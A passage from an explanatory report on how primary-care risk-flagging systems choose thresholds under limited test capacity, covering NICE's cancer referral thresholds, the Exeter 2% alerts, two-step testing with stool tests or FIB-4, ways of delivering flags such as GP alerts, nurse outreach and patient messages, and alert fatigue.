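Suppose the hospital has only 248 colonoscopies for flagged patients. With threshold B, referrals fill these slots exactly and the hospital finds 50 cancers. With threshold A, it gets 1,070 referrals for the same 248 slots. If it books patients in an order unrelated to risk, it finds 248 × 80/1,070, or about 19 cancers. In practice, the other 822 people would probably wait rather than go without, but the queue would grow over the following months.

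The random order causes this loss. If the hospital booked A's patients from the highest score down, the first 248 would be the people B flags, and it would find 50 cancers. It would also know whom to call next if ten more slots opened. But booking offices usually can't do this, because they have a referral letter without a score. Chan, Han and colleagues (2026), in *Deployment of AI-Assisted Interventions*, point out that many services fill slots first come, first served, and that some avoid ranking because they consider it unfair. In such a service, the threshold has to limit referrals to the patients with the highest scores, because the booking order won't put them first.

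Singh, Shah and Vickers (2023), in *Assessing the net benefit of machine learning models*, propose calculating "realized net benefit", the net benefit a service can achieve with the resources it has. In the example, A's net benefit falls from 0.0049 to about 0.0011 when 248 slots are filled at random, while B's stays at 0.0044. A service can calculate this before it switches the flags on.

Singh and colleagues also distinguish a fixed limit on capacity from one that a service can exceed with extra expense or harm. In their example, an intensive care unit has three beds, and staff can convert surgical beds for patients at very high risk. The extra beds recover some of the lost benefit, but each false positive in one of them does more harm. A hospital that could buy extra colonoscopies from a private clinic would be in a similar position. If it judged each unnecessary private test to be twice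 as costly, p for those tests would rise from 3% to about 5.8%. The extra 822 patients have an average risk of 3.65%, so buying private tests for the whole group would not be justified.

Some patients also ask for help without a flag, and some flagged patients never come. Chan and colleagues illustrate this with 100 people and 20 slots. Each person has a 10% chance of requesting the service, which a flag raises to 60%, and the benefit of serving a person ranges evenly from 0 to 1. Flagging the 10% who would benefit most leaves five slots empty and gives a total benefit of about 9.8. Flagging the top 20% fills the slots exactly, for a total of 14.0. Flagging the top 30% produces 25 requests for the 20 slots, but the total rises slightly to 14.2 because flagged people take a larger share of the slots. At 40% the total falls back to 14.0 because the extra flagged people have less to gain.

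Chan and colleagues conclude from this that a service should find the threshold that just fills its slots and the threshold that gives the highest average benefit per slot, and use whichever is lower. In their example, most of the gain comes from filling the slots, and going beyond that adds little. If nobody comes without a flag, the rule is to fill the slots with the highest scorers. If only 60% of flagged patients accepted a colonoscopy, the hospital with 248 slots would need about 413 flags to fill them.

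The basic version of this model fits a colonoscopy service imperfectly because it assumes that everyone is equally likely to ask for a colonoscopy without a flag. People who do ask usually have symptoms and so a higher risk, and crowding them out with flagged patients could do harm. Chan and colleagues have an extended version in which the chance of asking depends on risk, and the same rule holds with adjusted numbers. To use this version, a health service would need local data on who comes and why.

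Limited capacity also affects the choice of score. In *A simulation-based evaluation of machine learning models for clinical decision support*, a study of hospital readmissions, staff saw about the same number of patients with either of two models, but the model with an AUROC of 0.85 directed them to many more of the patients who would otherwise have been readmitted than the model with 0.73. When the difference in AUROC is smaller, the model with the lower AUROC can do better. In simulations by Chan and colleagues based on sepsis data from eight New York hospitals, a model with an AUROC of 0.806 achieved up to 22.8% more benefit than one with 0.826. This is possible because the AUROC also covers thresholds that a service with few slots would never use. In the same simulations, commonly used thresholds lost up to 40% of the achievable benefit. Both studies simulated hospital patients, so the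 size of the effect in general practice is unknown.

### Why English cancer tools alert at 2%

The best-known threshold for cancer referral in England comes from the National Institute for Health and Care Excellence (NICE). Its 2015 guideline on suspected cancer recommends urgent referral or investigation for symptoms and test results with a positive predictive value of at least 3%. Few recommendations in the previous guideline had used a value below 5%. The committee agreed on 3% to improve diagnosis, after considering the expense and clinical drawbacks of a broader guideline.

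In its *Stakeholder consultation comments table*, NICE describes its approach as pragmatic and consensus-based, and says stakeholders found it broadly reasonable. NICE did not derive the 3% threshold from a published ratio of harms. Lowering the threshold from 5% to 3% still implies a ratio, because it treats finding one cancer as worth 32 unnecessary investigations instead of 19. *NICE has missed a key opportunity to improve early cancer diagnosis*, an opinion article in the GP magazine Pulse, objected that the panel had given no cogent argument for applying 3% to simple combinations of symptoms instead of using a more sophisticated risk assessment.

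Researchers at the University of Exeter produced much of the evidence behind the 2015 guideline. Willie Hamilton, a GP and professor at Exeter, was the guideline's clinical lead and leads ERICA, a trial of tools that build the Exeter risk estimates into GPs' computers. The software company Informatica Systems developed the tools with the cancer charity Macmillan. According to *Protocol for a pragmatic cluster randomised controlled trial assessing the clinical effectiveness* (Hamilton, Mounce and colleagues, 2023), the software calculates the risk of several cancers every day for each patient aged 40 or over, using symptoms and blood results coded in the past year. If the risk of any one of the six cancers in the trial is 2% or more, a prompt showing the percentage appears when someone opens the patient's record.

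Burns, Fletcher and colleagues (2025) explain in *Clinical decision making and risk appraisal using electronic risk assessment tools* that the alert is set at 2%, below the referral threshold, so that clinicians can explore further symptoms. For example, a patient over 40 who has coughed up blood has a 2.4% risk of lung cancer, according to the research behind the tools. If the GP asks and learns that the patient has also lost weight, the risk is 9.2%. The GP can add the weight loss in the tool's symptom checker and see the new figure. An alert set at 3% would not have appeared when only the coughed-up blood was recorded.

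Missing data also support using the lower trigger. Hardly any GP codes every symptom, and one of the 18 GPs whom Burns and colleagues interviewed said there was "no way on God's earth" that they coded diarrhoea regularly. A patient with a calculated risk of 2% may therefore have a higher real risk. But GPs also said they mostly code the symptoms they already consider important, so the alert often concerns a cancer they are already investigating.

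Moore, Price and colleagues (2021), in *The impact of changing risk thresholds on the number of people*, estimated how many more cases would qualify for urgent investigation if the referral threshold were lower. They searched the 2016 records of 150,921 English patients aged 40 or over for features of 11 cancers. At a threshold of 3%, they counted 8,576 qualifying cases, with some patients qualifying for more than one cancer. At 2% there were 9,291, or 8% more, and at 1% there were 19,517, more than twice as many as at 3%. For cancers of the oesophagus and stomach, the number rose from 211 at 3% to 249 at 2% and 5,044 at 1%.

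If GPs referred every patient who triggered a 2% alert, urgent investigations for these cancers might rise by about 8%. The true figure could be higher, because the researchers could not see symptoms recorded only in free text, which matter most at the lower thresholds. But about 20% more cases qualified at 3% than GPs referred, so GPs would probably not refer everyone at 2% either. Moore and colleagues did not measure any benefit, and they warn against assuming that 8% more investigation would bring an 8% improvement in the stage at which cancers are found.

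The alert itself also takes time. *Association between cancer risk assessment tool use and GP consultation duration* compared consultations in 13 practices in the ERICA trial and found that those with an alert lasted almost four minutes longer on average. Whole sessions did not run longer, perhaps because GPs made up the time elsewhere.

It is still unclear whether 2% is the best trigger. In October 2026, *Cancer diagnosis and detection theme blog, by Professor Gary Abel* (Abel, 2026) described the Exeter group as still trialling the tools. Even a clear result from ERICA would not settle the question, because the trial compares practices with 2% alerts to practices with none, and no practice has alerts at 3%.

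Two practices using the same threshold, such as 2%, would flag different people if they used different tools. A Macmillan evaluation compared the Exeter scores with those of QCancer, another English risk calculator, and found a correlation of only 0.25, where 1 would be perfect agreement. The match was poorest for colorectal, lung and pancreatic cancer.

### Adding a cheap second test

A service can keep a low threshold without overloading its colonoscopists if flagged patients first take a cheaper test to help decide who needs a colonoscopy. For bowel cancer this can be a faecal immunochemical test (FIT), which detects traces of blood in a stool sample that the patient collects at home.

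Suppose that the 1,070 people flagged at threshold A in the example all do a stool test with 90% sensitivity and 90% specificity. Of the 80 with cancer, 72 test positive, as do 99 of the 990 without. The hospital does 171 colonoscopies and finds 72 cancers (42%). At threshold B without a stool test, it did 248 colonoscopies to find 50. Using threshold A with the stool test leaves 77 of those 248 slots free, so the service could lower the flag threshold further.

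In exchange, the service has to handle 1,070 stool tests, and eight people with cancer get a false all-clear. If three in ten patients did not return the kit, the service would find about 50 cancers, the same as with threshold B, but with only 120 colonoscopies.

The calculation assumes that the two tests err independently, so that the stool test is as accurate in flagged people as in everyone else with the same disease status. That may be untrue, because bleeding from a stomach ulcer or piles can lower haemoglobin enough to trigger a flag and also turn the stool test positive in someone without cancer. If the stool test were wrongly positive in 30% of the flagged people without cancer, there would be 297 false positives instead of 99, and the hospital would need 369 colonoscopies to find the 72 cancers. With 248 slots filled at random from the people positive on both tests, it would find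 about 48 cancers, slightly fewer than with threshold B alone.

The two tests' errors can also be related among people with cancer. If the stool test tended to miss the cancers that change a blood count, its sensitivity in flagged patients might be only 70%, finding 56 of the 80 cancers. If both tests tended to detect the same bleeding tumours, its sensitivity might be above 90%. To find out, a service has to measure the stool test's sensitivity in flagged patients, which requires colonoscopies for at least a sample of those who test negative.

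English guidance already uses two steps for some cancers. NICE does not apply its 3% threshold to tests that GPs can routinely order. A lower threshold makes sense for these tests because an unnecessary stool test does less harm than an unnecessary colonoscopy. Moore and colleagues estimated the effect for 1,776 patients whose features of colorectal cancer fell short of 3% but qualified them for a stool test. With an expected positive rate of 15.9%, about 282 of them would go on to urgent referral. Lowering the referral threshold to 1% without using the test would have sent all 1,776. The estimate does not include the number of cancers among the 1,494 patients expected to test negative.

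The intermediate test can have its own thresholds. CA125 is a protein in the blood that can be raised in ovarian cancer. A January 2026 draft of NICE's *Suspected cancer* (2026) proposed measuring it in people aged 40 or over with suspicious symptoms, and arranging an ultrasound scan if the result was above a threshold that depends on age.

For cancers of the oesophagus and stomach, Moore and colleagues note that GPs have no such test, so a lower threshold would add directly to the demand for endoscopy. According to EconoTimes' *England Begins Five-Year Trial of Blood Tests to Guide Cancer Referrals* (2026), a trial announced in November 2026 will examine whether blood tests can help GPs decide which patients with abdominal symptoms need cancer investigations. It could involve more than 20,000 patients aged 45 or over.

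In liver disease, the cheap FIB-4 test comes first, followed by a liver stiffness scan. In a trial planned by the Medical University of South Carolina and listed in Biotech Hunter's *Advanced Fibrosis Detection for MASLD in Primary Care*, software will recommend a scan for patients with fatty liver disease whose FIB-4 is above the usual lower cut-off for their age. It will encourage GPs to refer patients whose liver stiffness is above 8 kilopascals. If the 62-year-old woman with a score of 2.33 had fatty liver disease, the software would recommend a scan, but it would encourage referral only if her liver stiffness was above 8 kilopascals.

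A Los Angeles hospital in the Kaiser Permanente health system introduced a similar tool in 2018. It recommended a scan for patients with a FIB-4 of at least 1.3, and a scan and a referral above 3.25. Stein, Mittal and colleagues (2023), in *To scan or not to scan*, counted 115 scans in the three years before and 843 in the three years after. The number of patients whose scans showed the most advanced scarring rose from 33 to 139, although their share of those scanned fell from 28.7% to 16.5%. The study had no comparison hospital, and some of the increase probably came from training and growing familiarity with the scan. In the minority of patients who had a biopsy, it disagreed with the scan in 23% of cases, and each time the scan had overestimated the scarring.

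### Who should choose the threshold

The developer understands the risk score best and has the data to show how sensitivity and specificity change with the threshold. But the best threshold also depends on how many tests a service can provide and how many patients accept them, and the developer knows neither. Developers also have reasons to prefer a low threshold, because a missed cancer is worse publicity than an unnecessary colonoscopy, and the hospital pays for the colonoscopy. They should therefore publish results for a range of thresholds and leave the choice to others.

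There is good reason not to let each GP set the threshold, even though GPs know their patients and do the work that every alert creates. *Decision curve analysis revisited* notes that clinicians typically weigh harms subjectively and that their judgements vary. Two people with the same blood count could therefore get different treatment at neighbouring practices. A GP tired of alerts might also raise the threshold for reasons unrelated to the patients.

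The same paper notes that the weighing varies from patient to patient, and that patients have the strongest claim to decide, since they undergo the colonoscopy or live with the missed cancer. One person might want the test at a 1% risk and another might refuse it at 10%. But patients can't set the threshold for a flag, because the software applies it before anyone has spoken to them. A flagged patient can decline a test, but a person without a flag is never offered one. This favours a lower threshold for starting a conversation than for booking a test, as with the English cancer tools. A lower threshold works only if the GP tells the patient about the risk. In Burns and colleagues' study, one GP said of the percentage, "it's their risk", but most thought percentages were unsuitable for patients.

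A patient's choice also affects other people when tests are scarce. Someone who insists on a colonoscopy at a risk of 1% may delay it for someone whose risk is 10%. Only the health system has information on everyone who needs the same slots, so it should set the threshold for flags. It should do this openly and involve clinicians and patients, as NICE did when it consulted on the 3% figure. GPs and patients should then decide what to do about each flag. NICE's *Suspected cancer* (2015) takes this approach to referral, since its recommendations are not mandatory and NICE expects professionals to consider each patient's preferences and values.

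A health system risks presenting a shortage of tests as a medical judgement. In the example, threshold B is the right choice with 248 colonoscopies and no second test, but at a p of 3% the service would choose A if it had enough tests. It should publish both thresholds. Because there are too few colonoscopies, 30 people with undiagnosed cancer whom A would flag get no flag under B.

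## Who receives the flag, when, and in what form

Once a service has chosen a threshold, it must decide whom to tell about the patients above it. The obvious recipient is the GP, who can get an on-screen alert during a consultation, an inbox message or a list of patients to work through. The flag can also go to a nurse or specialist team that serves many practices, or straight to the patient. Sometimes the laboratory can run a second test before anyone reads the first result.

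### Alerts on the GP's screen

An interruptive alert opens over whatever the GP is doing and stays there until the GP responds or closes it. If the woman with a haemoglobin of 10.8 comes in about a sore knee, a box about untreated anaemia may appear while the GP is prescribing painkillers. The GP has to order a test or decline. The advantage is that the patient is in the room and can answer questions. But the alert never appears if she doesn't come in, and GPs who see many such boxes close some of them unread.

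A passive panel shows the same information in a fixed part of the screen and requires no response. Because it doesn't interrupt anyone, it is easy to overlook. *A Multilevel Primary Care Intervention to Improve Follow-Up* (Atlas, Tosteson and colleagues, 2023) tested reminders of this kind in 44 US practices. The 11,980 patients were overdue for follow-up of an abnormal result from bowel, cervical, breast or lung cancer screening. In one group of practices, the record showed the abnormal result and the recommended follow-up whenever staff or the patient opened it. Within 120 days, 22.7% of patients in these practices had completed the follow-up, compared with 22.9% in practices without reminders.

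In two other groups, patients who were still overdue also got a letter after two weeks and a phone call after four. Completion rose to 31.0% in one group. It was almost the same, at 31.4%, in the other, where a navigator also called later to help with problems such as transport and housing. The reminders alone therefore had no measurable effect, and even with the letter and the call, more than two-thirds of patients had not completed follow-up after four months. The trial ran during the COVID-19 pandemic, which may have kept all the figures low.

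Atlas and colleagues did not test an interruptive alert. A trial under way at UPMC, a health system based in Pittsburgh, directly compares passive and interruptive alerts. Its protocol, *Machine Learning Prediction and Reducing Overdoses With Electronic Health Record Nudges (mPROVEN)* (2026), describes software that estimates patients' risk of an opioid overdose. Some practices see only a passive flag, some see the flag and interruptive prompts, and the rest see neither. Results are due by mid-2027.

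### Inbox messages and practice lists

An inbox message can reach the GP before the patient's next visit, but it arrives among test results, hospital letters and prescription requests, and the GP has to contact the patient. Murphy, Wu, Thomas and colleagues (2015), in *Electronic trigger-based intervention to reduce delays in diagnostic evaluation for cancer*, tested such messages, with a human check before sending. Their software searched the records of about 118,400 patients at a US veterans' facility and a private health system for signs of lung, bowel or prostate cancer that nobody had followed up. It flagged 1,256 patients, but when the researchers read their records, they found that only 749 needed follow-up. Without that check, about 40% of the messages would have been unnecessary.

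In *Communicating Findings of Delayed Diagnostic Evaluation to Primary Care Providers*, Meyer, Murphy and Singh (2016) contacted the clinicians of 369 patients and left another 364 patients to usual care, after excluding 16 whose clinicians had moved on. Each clinician first got a secure email. If there was no follow-up after a week, the researchers phoned up to three times, and if nobody answered they told the clinic director. The emails led to follow-up for 41 of the 369 patients (11%), the calls for 225 of the remaining 328 (69%), and telling the directors for 5 of the last 11.

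These figures probably overstate how well phone calls work compared with emails, because the emails had only a week to work and some clinicians may have acted later on a message they had already read. Many patients would also have been evaluated without any message. About seven months after the abnormal finding, 52.2% of control patients had had a diagnostic evaluation, compared with 73.4% of those whose clinicians got a message. For signs of bowel cancer, the median wait was 104 days with a message and 200 days without. In 92 cases, the researchers reached somebody by phone but still found no follow-up, and they did not ask why. Calls to nurses worked about as well as calls to doctors, so the call need not go to a doctor.

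A practice list puts the flagged patients on one page, so that someone can review them at a quiet time and phone those who need a test. In interviews for *Adoption, acceptance, and use of a decision support tool* (2024), most practices with Future Health Today reported using only its on-screen prompt, not its list. The nurses, who might have worked through the list, did not see the tool's recommendations as part of their role. A practice probably won't use a list unless it gives someone the job and the time to do it.

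### A nurse or specialist team

A central team can take the first steps instead of the practice. Geisinger, a health system in Pennsylvania, has run such a programme since 2019. It uses a blood-count model from Medial EarlySign, the company behind ColonFlag. *Cancer Screening Outreach Guided by Machine Learning* (Park, Chan and colleagues, 2026) describes the programme. Each week the software scores about 450 blood counts from patients aged 50 to 75 who are overdue for bowel screening, and it flags about 11. A nurse reads each flagged patient's chart and removes those who have died, are in hospital or are having chemotherapy.

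The nurse then phones the patient on behalf of the GP's office and says that an "additional analysis" suggests a higher than normal risk of several bowel conditions. If the patient agrees, the nurse books a colonoscopy. If not, the nurse offers an appointment with the GP. After three unanswered calls, the patient gets a certified letter. This route fails when patients do not answer or do not want the test, or when the chart omits care they had elsewhere.

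A Geisinger (2022) news release reported significant findings in 70% of the high-risk group. The abstract of the primary paper, *Collaboration to Improve Colorectal Cancer Screening Using Machine Learning* (Underberger, Boell and colleagues, 2022), reports that the programme scheduled colonoscopies for 68.1% of flagged patients and that "of these flagged patients" about 70% had a significant finding. That cannot mean 70% of everyone flagged, since more people would then have had a finding than had an appointment. A trade report, *Algorithm Helps Identify People at High Risk of Colon Cancer* (Raths, 2022), gives the 70% as a share of those scheduled, which would mean about 48% of flagged patients had a finding. But a finding requires a colonoscopy, so the denominator may be only the patients who attended. Neither the abstract nor the trade report gives the number flagged out of the 25,610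 overdue patients.

Park and colleagues studied the programme over a longer period, from July 2019 to December 2022, and counted completed colonoscopies.

| Outcome | Group | Share |
|---|---|---|
| Colonoscopy scheduled | Flagged patients, 2022 paper | 68.1% |
| Colonoscopy within six months | 1,521 flagged scores | 16.0% |
| Colonoscopy within six months | 60,964 scores below the threshold | 6.0% |
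| Cancer found | Flagged, with a colonoscopy | 6.4% |
| Cancer found | Below the threshold, with a colonoscopy | 0.8% |

The gap between 68.1% and 16.0% exists partly because some patients miss or cancel appointments, some go to hospitals outside Geisinger, and some have the colonoscopy after more than six months. Even so, the 16.0% is the safer guide for a service planning something similar, because it counts completed colonoscopies.

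Park and colleagues estimated the effect of the calls by comparing patients just above the threshold with patients just below it, who had nearly the same risk but got no call. The programme raised the share of patients who had a colonoscopy within six months by 6.9 percentage points, from about 6%. Geisinger set aside 16 nurse hours a week for about 11 flags, or roughly 1.4 hours per flag and 20 hours per additional colonoscopy.

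Park and colleagues also report that the programme cut deaths within two years by 6.2 percentage points at the threshold. This is hard to believe, because the programme produced only about seven extra colonoscopies per 100 flagged patients. At the yield above, those would find less than one cancer, so they could hardly prevent six deaths. The chart review is a more likely explanation. The researchers left out 270 flagged scores because the nurse had found, for example, that the patient was dead or in hospital. Nobody reviewed the charts of patients below the threshold, so the sickest people stayed in that group.

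Maccabi, an Israeli health organisation, also used Medial EarlySign's technology, but it told doctors about flagged patients and left the follow-up to the doctors. *AI tool successfully identifies patients at high risk of CRC*, in Becker's ASC Review, reports that the tool flagged 688 of 79,000 overdue patients and that 254 of them (37%) had a colonoscopy. Doctors found 19 cancers and 22 advanced polyps, so 16% of those examined had one or the other. Geisinger's "significant finding" must therefore cover much more than cancers and advanced polyps, or its patients were very different. Maccabi's 37% is higher than Geisinger's 16.0%, but this does not show that doctors are better than nurses at persuading patients, because the countries and follow-up periods differ and Maccabi's figures have no comparison group.

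A flag can also go to specialists before it reaches the GP. A positive test for antinuclear antibodies, which bind to the body's own cell nuclei, can be a sign of autoimmune disease such as lupus, but many healthy people also test positive. *A Case Report in Using a Laboratory-Based Decision Support Alert* (2025) describes a trial in which software estimates the risk of autoimmune disease for each patient with a positive result. The alert, which the patient's clinicians cannot see, randomises the patient and sends the data to the study team in a daily report. For patients in the intervention group, the team reviews the score, tells the clinician if it is high and offers a faster appointment with a rheumatologist. Between June 2023 and the time of the case report, the software assessed 3,961 people and randomised 2,105.

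The trial aims to find out whether this shortens the time to diagnosis. After a laboratory machine broke, another company took over the testing and reported results differently, and later the name of the test changed. The software no longer recognised the results, so the alert stopped working. The clearest lesson so far is that the team has to monitor the number of flags itself, because GPs cannot notice when a hidden alert stops working.

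### Messages to patients

Patients who receive a message can supply information missing from their records. US guidelines recommend yearly low-dose CT scans for lung cancer to people aged 50 to 80 who have smoked the equivalent of a pack a day for 20 years and who still smoke or stopped within the past 15 years. More than 80% of patients have missing or wrong smoking data in their records, according to Healio's *‘Push this forward’* (2026). MyLungHealth, a tool in the online patient portal, asks patients for their smoking history and explains screening through text and videos. The clinician gets a notice when a patient uses it.

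Kukhareva and colleagues tested MyLungHealth on 31,303 adults with a history of smoking at two US health systems. They randomised individual patients (*The MyLungHealth study protocol*, 2024). Clinicians in both groups already had reminders and a risk calculator, so the trial measured what the patient tool added. In the larger part of the trial, which included 26,729 patients whose eligibility was unclear, eligibility was settled for 26.6% of the group with the tool and 6.9% of the control group. Most patients whose eligibility was settled were ineligible.

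For every 1,000 patients in this part, 47 were identified as eligible with the tool, compared with 23 without it. Clinicians ordered scans for 32 patients rather than 26, and 21 patients rather than 17 had a scan. Among the 4,574 patients whose records already showed they were eligible, orders rose from 19.2% to 20.5% and completed scans did not increase. The tool collected data well but led to few extra scans. Managed Healthcare Executive's *Patient-facing EHR tool improves lung cancer screening identification* (2026) reports that the researchers suggested adding automatic reminders, help from navigators, or scheduling during the visit.

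Another programme, mPATH-Lung, let eligible patients contact the screening service directly, according to UNC Health's *Digital Health Outreach Improves Lung Cancer Screening* (2025). DocWire News' *Automated Digital Health Program May Help Overcome Lung Cancer Screening Barriers* describes a weekly search of records for people with a history of smoking and an appointment in the next two weeks. These people were sent a link to a questionnaire by portal or text message. In the trial, 24.5% of the 669 patients in the programme had a chest CT, compared with 17.0% of 664 controls, according to HealthDay's *Direct-to-Patient Digital Health Program Improves Lung Cancer Screening Rates* (2025). The gain was bigger than MyLungHealth's, but mPATH-Lung randomised only people who had already answered the questions and proved eligible, while MyLungHealth also counted people who ignored the message.

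A message also misses people who do not use the internet. MyLungHealth excluded anyone who had not used the portal in the previous year, according to Veeva's *The MyLungHealth Study Protocol*, so its results would probably be worse across the whole population. A flag for possible cancer is harder to deliver this way than an invitation to screening, because a frightened patient may read it late on a Friday with nobody to ask.

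### A second test by the laboratory

If the second test needs no new sample, the laboratory can run it automatically. After finding the woman's low haemoglobin and small red cells, the laboratory could measure ferritin in blood left over from her kidney test. The GP would receive both results together and, if the ferritin was low, a comment recommending a bowel investigation. Similarly, a laboratory that finds a raised ALT could add AST and calculate FIB-4.

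When the laboratory runs follow-up tests on leftover blood, nobody has to remember to order them and the patient avoids another needle. However, the blood may be too old or there may be too little of it, and a stool test or liver scan always requires the patient to take part. The GP still has to act on the result, and a locum could file a low ferritin without acting on it as easily as a low haemoglobin. The laboratory also usually sees only the request form and its own past results, so it may recommend a colonoscopy to someone who had one last month.

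### What an alert should contain

The emails in Murphy and colleagues' trial gave the patient's name and record number and the name and date of the test. The clinician had to work out the rest. A more useful alert for the woman might look like this, with an invented risk figure:

> **Possible iron deficiency, no follow-up on record.** Haemoglobin 10.8 g/dL with small red cells on 3 June; 12.9 a year earlier. About 5 in 100 patients with similar results have bowel cancer. No ferritin, stool test or colonoscopy in this record. Suggested next step: stool test (order ready to sign). Remind me later / Patient declined / Not appropriate, because…

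The alert gives the reason for the flag first so that the GP can check it against the record. It shows the risk as a number of people out of 100, which the GP can repeat to the patient. The line about earlier tests refers to "this record" because the woman may have had tests elsewhere. The alert suggests one step, so the GP does not have to choose from a list. The reason is harder to state for a machine-learning score. The UPMC alerts link to a page of frequently asked questions about how the model works, how often it misclassifies patients and its main limitations.

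A clinician can accept a ready-made order in a click or two. In the UPMC trial, a prompt to prescribe naloxone, a drug that reverses opioid overdoses, appears with "order" already selected. This is reasonable for a safe medicine that might save a life. But a preselected colonoscopy order could send patients for an invasive test because the GP was in a hurry, so the alert should offer an order for the cheaper test.

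The liver trial planned in South Carolina will add steps before the clinician sees a patient's risk. According to Biotech Hunter, a recorded diagnosis of fatty liver disease will trigger a non-interruptive alert prompting the clinician to run the FIB-4 calculation. The clinician then sees the score, the risk and the guidance, and can order the scan from a prepared set of orders. No alert will appear for patients whose fatty liver has not been recorded, and a busy GP may not run the calculation.

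The ways a clinician can decline a prompt matter as much as the order it proposes. In the UPMC trial, a clinician can defer the naloxone prompt for 24 hours, dismiss it until the next visit, or record that the patient declined. Other prompts appear when the clinician prescribes something risky, such as a high opioid dose. If the clinician enters the short written reason requested, the prompt does not reappear for three months. For cancer flags, written reasons could also show developers where a rule goes wrong. For example, if GPs keep writing "already under the gastroenterologist", the software is missing referrals.

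### When to hold a flag back

Suppression rules stop the software from flagging patients who do not need another test. Penn Medicine (2025) mailed stool tests without checking whether patients already had a colonoscopy booked or another stool test in progress. Staff later reported that some did, so those kits duplicated work.

Murphy and colleagues wrote more careful rules. The rules ignored a positive stool test if the patient had had a colonoscopy in the previous five years. For iron-deficiency anaemia, they also excluded patients with another likely cause, such as pregnancy in the past year, heavy periods in the past five years, or surgery or a hospital stay in the past two weeks. The software withheld a flag for raised prostate-specific antigen if the patient had recently been diagnosed with prostatitis, an inflammation that can also raise the level. It flagged patients only after a waiting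 period of 30 days for lung findings, 60 for bowel and 90 for prostate.

Each exclusion can also hide a cancer. A woman of 50 who had heavy periods four years ago may now be losing blood from a bowel tumour. The software can also suppress the flag too early. The prostate rule counted a request for a urology referral as follow-up, so a lost referral would still have suppressed the flag. The bowel rule required a completed colonoscopy, so it caught lost referrals but also flagged patients who were still waiting for the procedure. A good compromise is to suppress the flag once a GP makes a referral and bring it back if no result has arrived by a set date.

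Even careful rules flag many patients by mistake. Atlas and colleagues' software had already excluded about 11,000 patients who had completed their follow-up. When staff read the charts of the 11,980 patients in the trial, they found that 3,800 (32%) should also have been excluded, for reasons such as an earlier cancer, a move to another practice or follow-up the software had missed. This is a strong reason to have someone read the record before contacting a clinician or a patient.

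### Comparing the routes

| Route | Patients it can reach | Speed | Staff time | GP's control |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Interruptive alert | Those who have a consultation | Immediate at a visit, which may be months away | Part of the consultation | High, with the patient present |
| Passive panel | The same, if the GP looks | The same | Very little | High |
| Inbox message | Everyone with a flag | Days to months | GP time between consultations, plus any record check | High |
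| Practice list | Everyone with a flag, if someone opens the list | Depends on how often staff use it | Hours in every practice | High |
| Central team | Those who answer a call or letter | Days to weeks | About 1.4 nurse hours per flag at Geisinger | Low, unless the team asks the GP first |
| Message to patient | Those who use a portal or read texts | Same day | Little to send, more to answer questions | Low at first |
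| Second laboratory test | Those with a usable sample | Hours to days | Little | High once the result arrives |

The best choice depends mainly on how many flags there are and how urgent they are. Geisinger can use a nurse because its threshold produces about 11 flags a week. At 1.4 hours per flag, 1,000 flags a week would occupy nearly 40 full-time nurses. A FIB-4 threshold of 1.3 could easily flag that many in a large health system. There, it makes more sense to start with a cheap automatic test and call only the patients whose second result is also abnormal.

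Routes can also be combined. When Kaiser Permanente Washington patients were due for another yearly lung scan, their doctors received an order ready to sign four weeks before the due date, and the patients got reminders to book. AuntMinnie's *Stepped reminders boost CT lung cancer screening* (2026) reports that 75.5% completed the scan, compared with 47.4% without these steps. Educational messages and letters did not help (59.2% of patients who got them had the scan, against 63.3% of those who did not). All 1,837 patients had already had one scan, so they were more willing than most, and the trial did not separate the effect of the order from that of the reminders. Still, the GP of the woman with anaemia could receive the same kind of order, along with a ferritin result from the laboratory. If no stool test had arrived after two weeks, a nurse could check her record and phone her.

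## Alert fatigue and the effect on consultations

An alert about the woman's anaemia would be one of many messages her GP sees that day. *Effects of workload, work complexity, and repeated alerts on alert fatigue* (Ancker, Edwards and colleagues, 2017) covers 112 primary-care clinicians in a New York network. A typical clinician there received about 4,200 reminders and nearly 1,000 drug-safety alerts a year.

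### Overload and learned distrust

Alert fatigue is the decline in clinicians' attention as alerts multiply or prove unhelpful. A GP may be overloaded, with more messages than time to sort them, so that good alerts go unread along with bad ones. A GP may also learn to distrust alerts because they are usually wrong or useless, and stop reading them even on a quiet day. Reducing overload requires sending fewer alerts, even if some good ones are lost, whereas distrust has to be addressed by making alerts more accurate.

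Researchers call learned distrust of alarms the "cry wolf" phenomenon. According to *Effects of Trust, Self-Confidence, and Feedback on the Use of Decision Automation*, designers set thresholds low to avoid missing a dangerous event, so most alarms are false, and operators then respond more slowly or not at all. A cancer alert can have this effect even if its risk estimate is accurate. If a GP investigates 50 patients who each have a 2% risk, on average one has cancer, but there is more than a one in three chance that none does. Burns and colleagues point out that GPs working near the English referral threshold get little feedback on whether their decisions were good.

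Ancker and colleagues looked for signs of overload and waning attention in 1.27 million reminders about recommended care, such as vaccines and cancer screening. Clinicians who received one more reminder per visit than their colleagues were 30% less likely to accept any given reminder. A GP who sees three reminders per visit and accepts 20% of them accepts 0.6 per visit. If adding a fourth reminder caused the same 30% drop, acceptance would fall to 14%, and the GP would accept 0.56 per visit. However, the study compared different clinicians, and those with more reminders may also have had more complicated patients.

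The number of patients or visits per year made no difference, so the problem seems to be the load within a consultation rather than a busy practice. But overload does not explain everything, since clinicians who received more drug alerts were more likely to accept reminders, perhaps because of some unmeasured difference between their patients.

Ancker and colleagues found that more than a quarter of reminders were repeats for the same clinician and patient within a year. Acceptance fell by 10% for each five-percentage-point rise in this share, after adjusting for the number of reminders. This fits learned distrust better than volume alone. Ancker and colleagues treated repeats as part of overload, because separating useful messages from useless ones takes effort. They used repetition as a stand-in for usefulness because they could not read a million alerts to judge each one.

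Ancker and colleagues also tested whether clinicians get used to an alert over time, however useful it is. Acceptance peaked early and then fell for only one of six new reminders. That reminder was for flu vaccination, and patients who came late in the season had probably been vaccinated elsewhere. However, six reminders is a small sample, and they cite an earlier study in which responses to clinical trial recruitment alerts fell from about 50% to 35% over 36 weeks.

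Dismissal can also become a habit. Wang, Goh and colleagues (2022), in *Habit and Automaticity in Medical Alert Override*, analysed 66,049 alerts in a Singapore hospital about patients who had had a urinary catheter for a long time. The alert came back each time a doctor opened the record, until somebody gave a reason for keeping the catheter or ordered its removal. Doctors dismissed 91.2% of the alerts, and they dismissed 72.5% of all alerts in under three seconds. The researchers modelled the strength of the habit, H, with a learning rule:

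new H = H + α × (a − H)

Here a is 1 if the doctor dismisses the alert and 0 otherwise, and α is the learning rate. If α is 0.1 and H starts at 0, ten dismissals in a row raise H to 0.65. One proper response then lowers it only to 0.59. A rise of one standard deviation in H was associated with 64% to 81% higher odds of dismissing the next alert.

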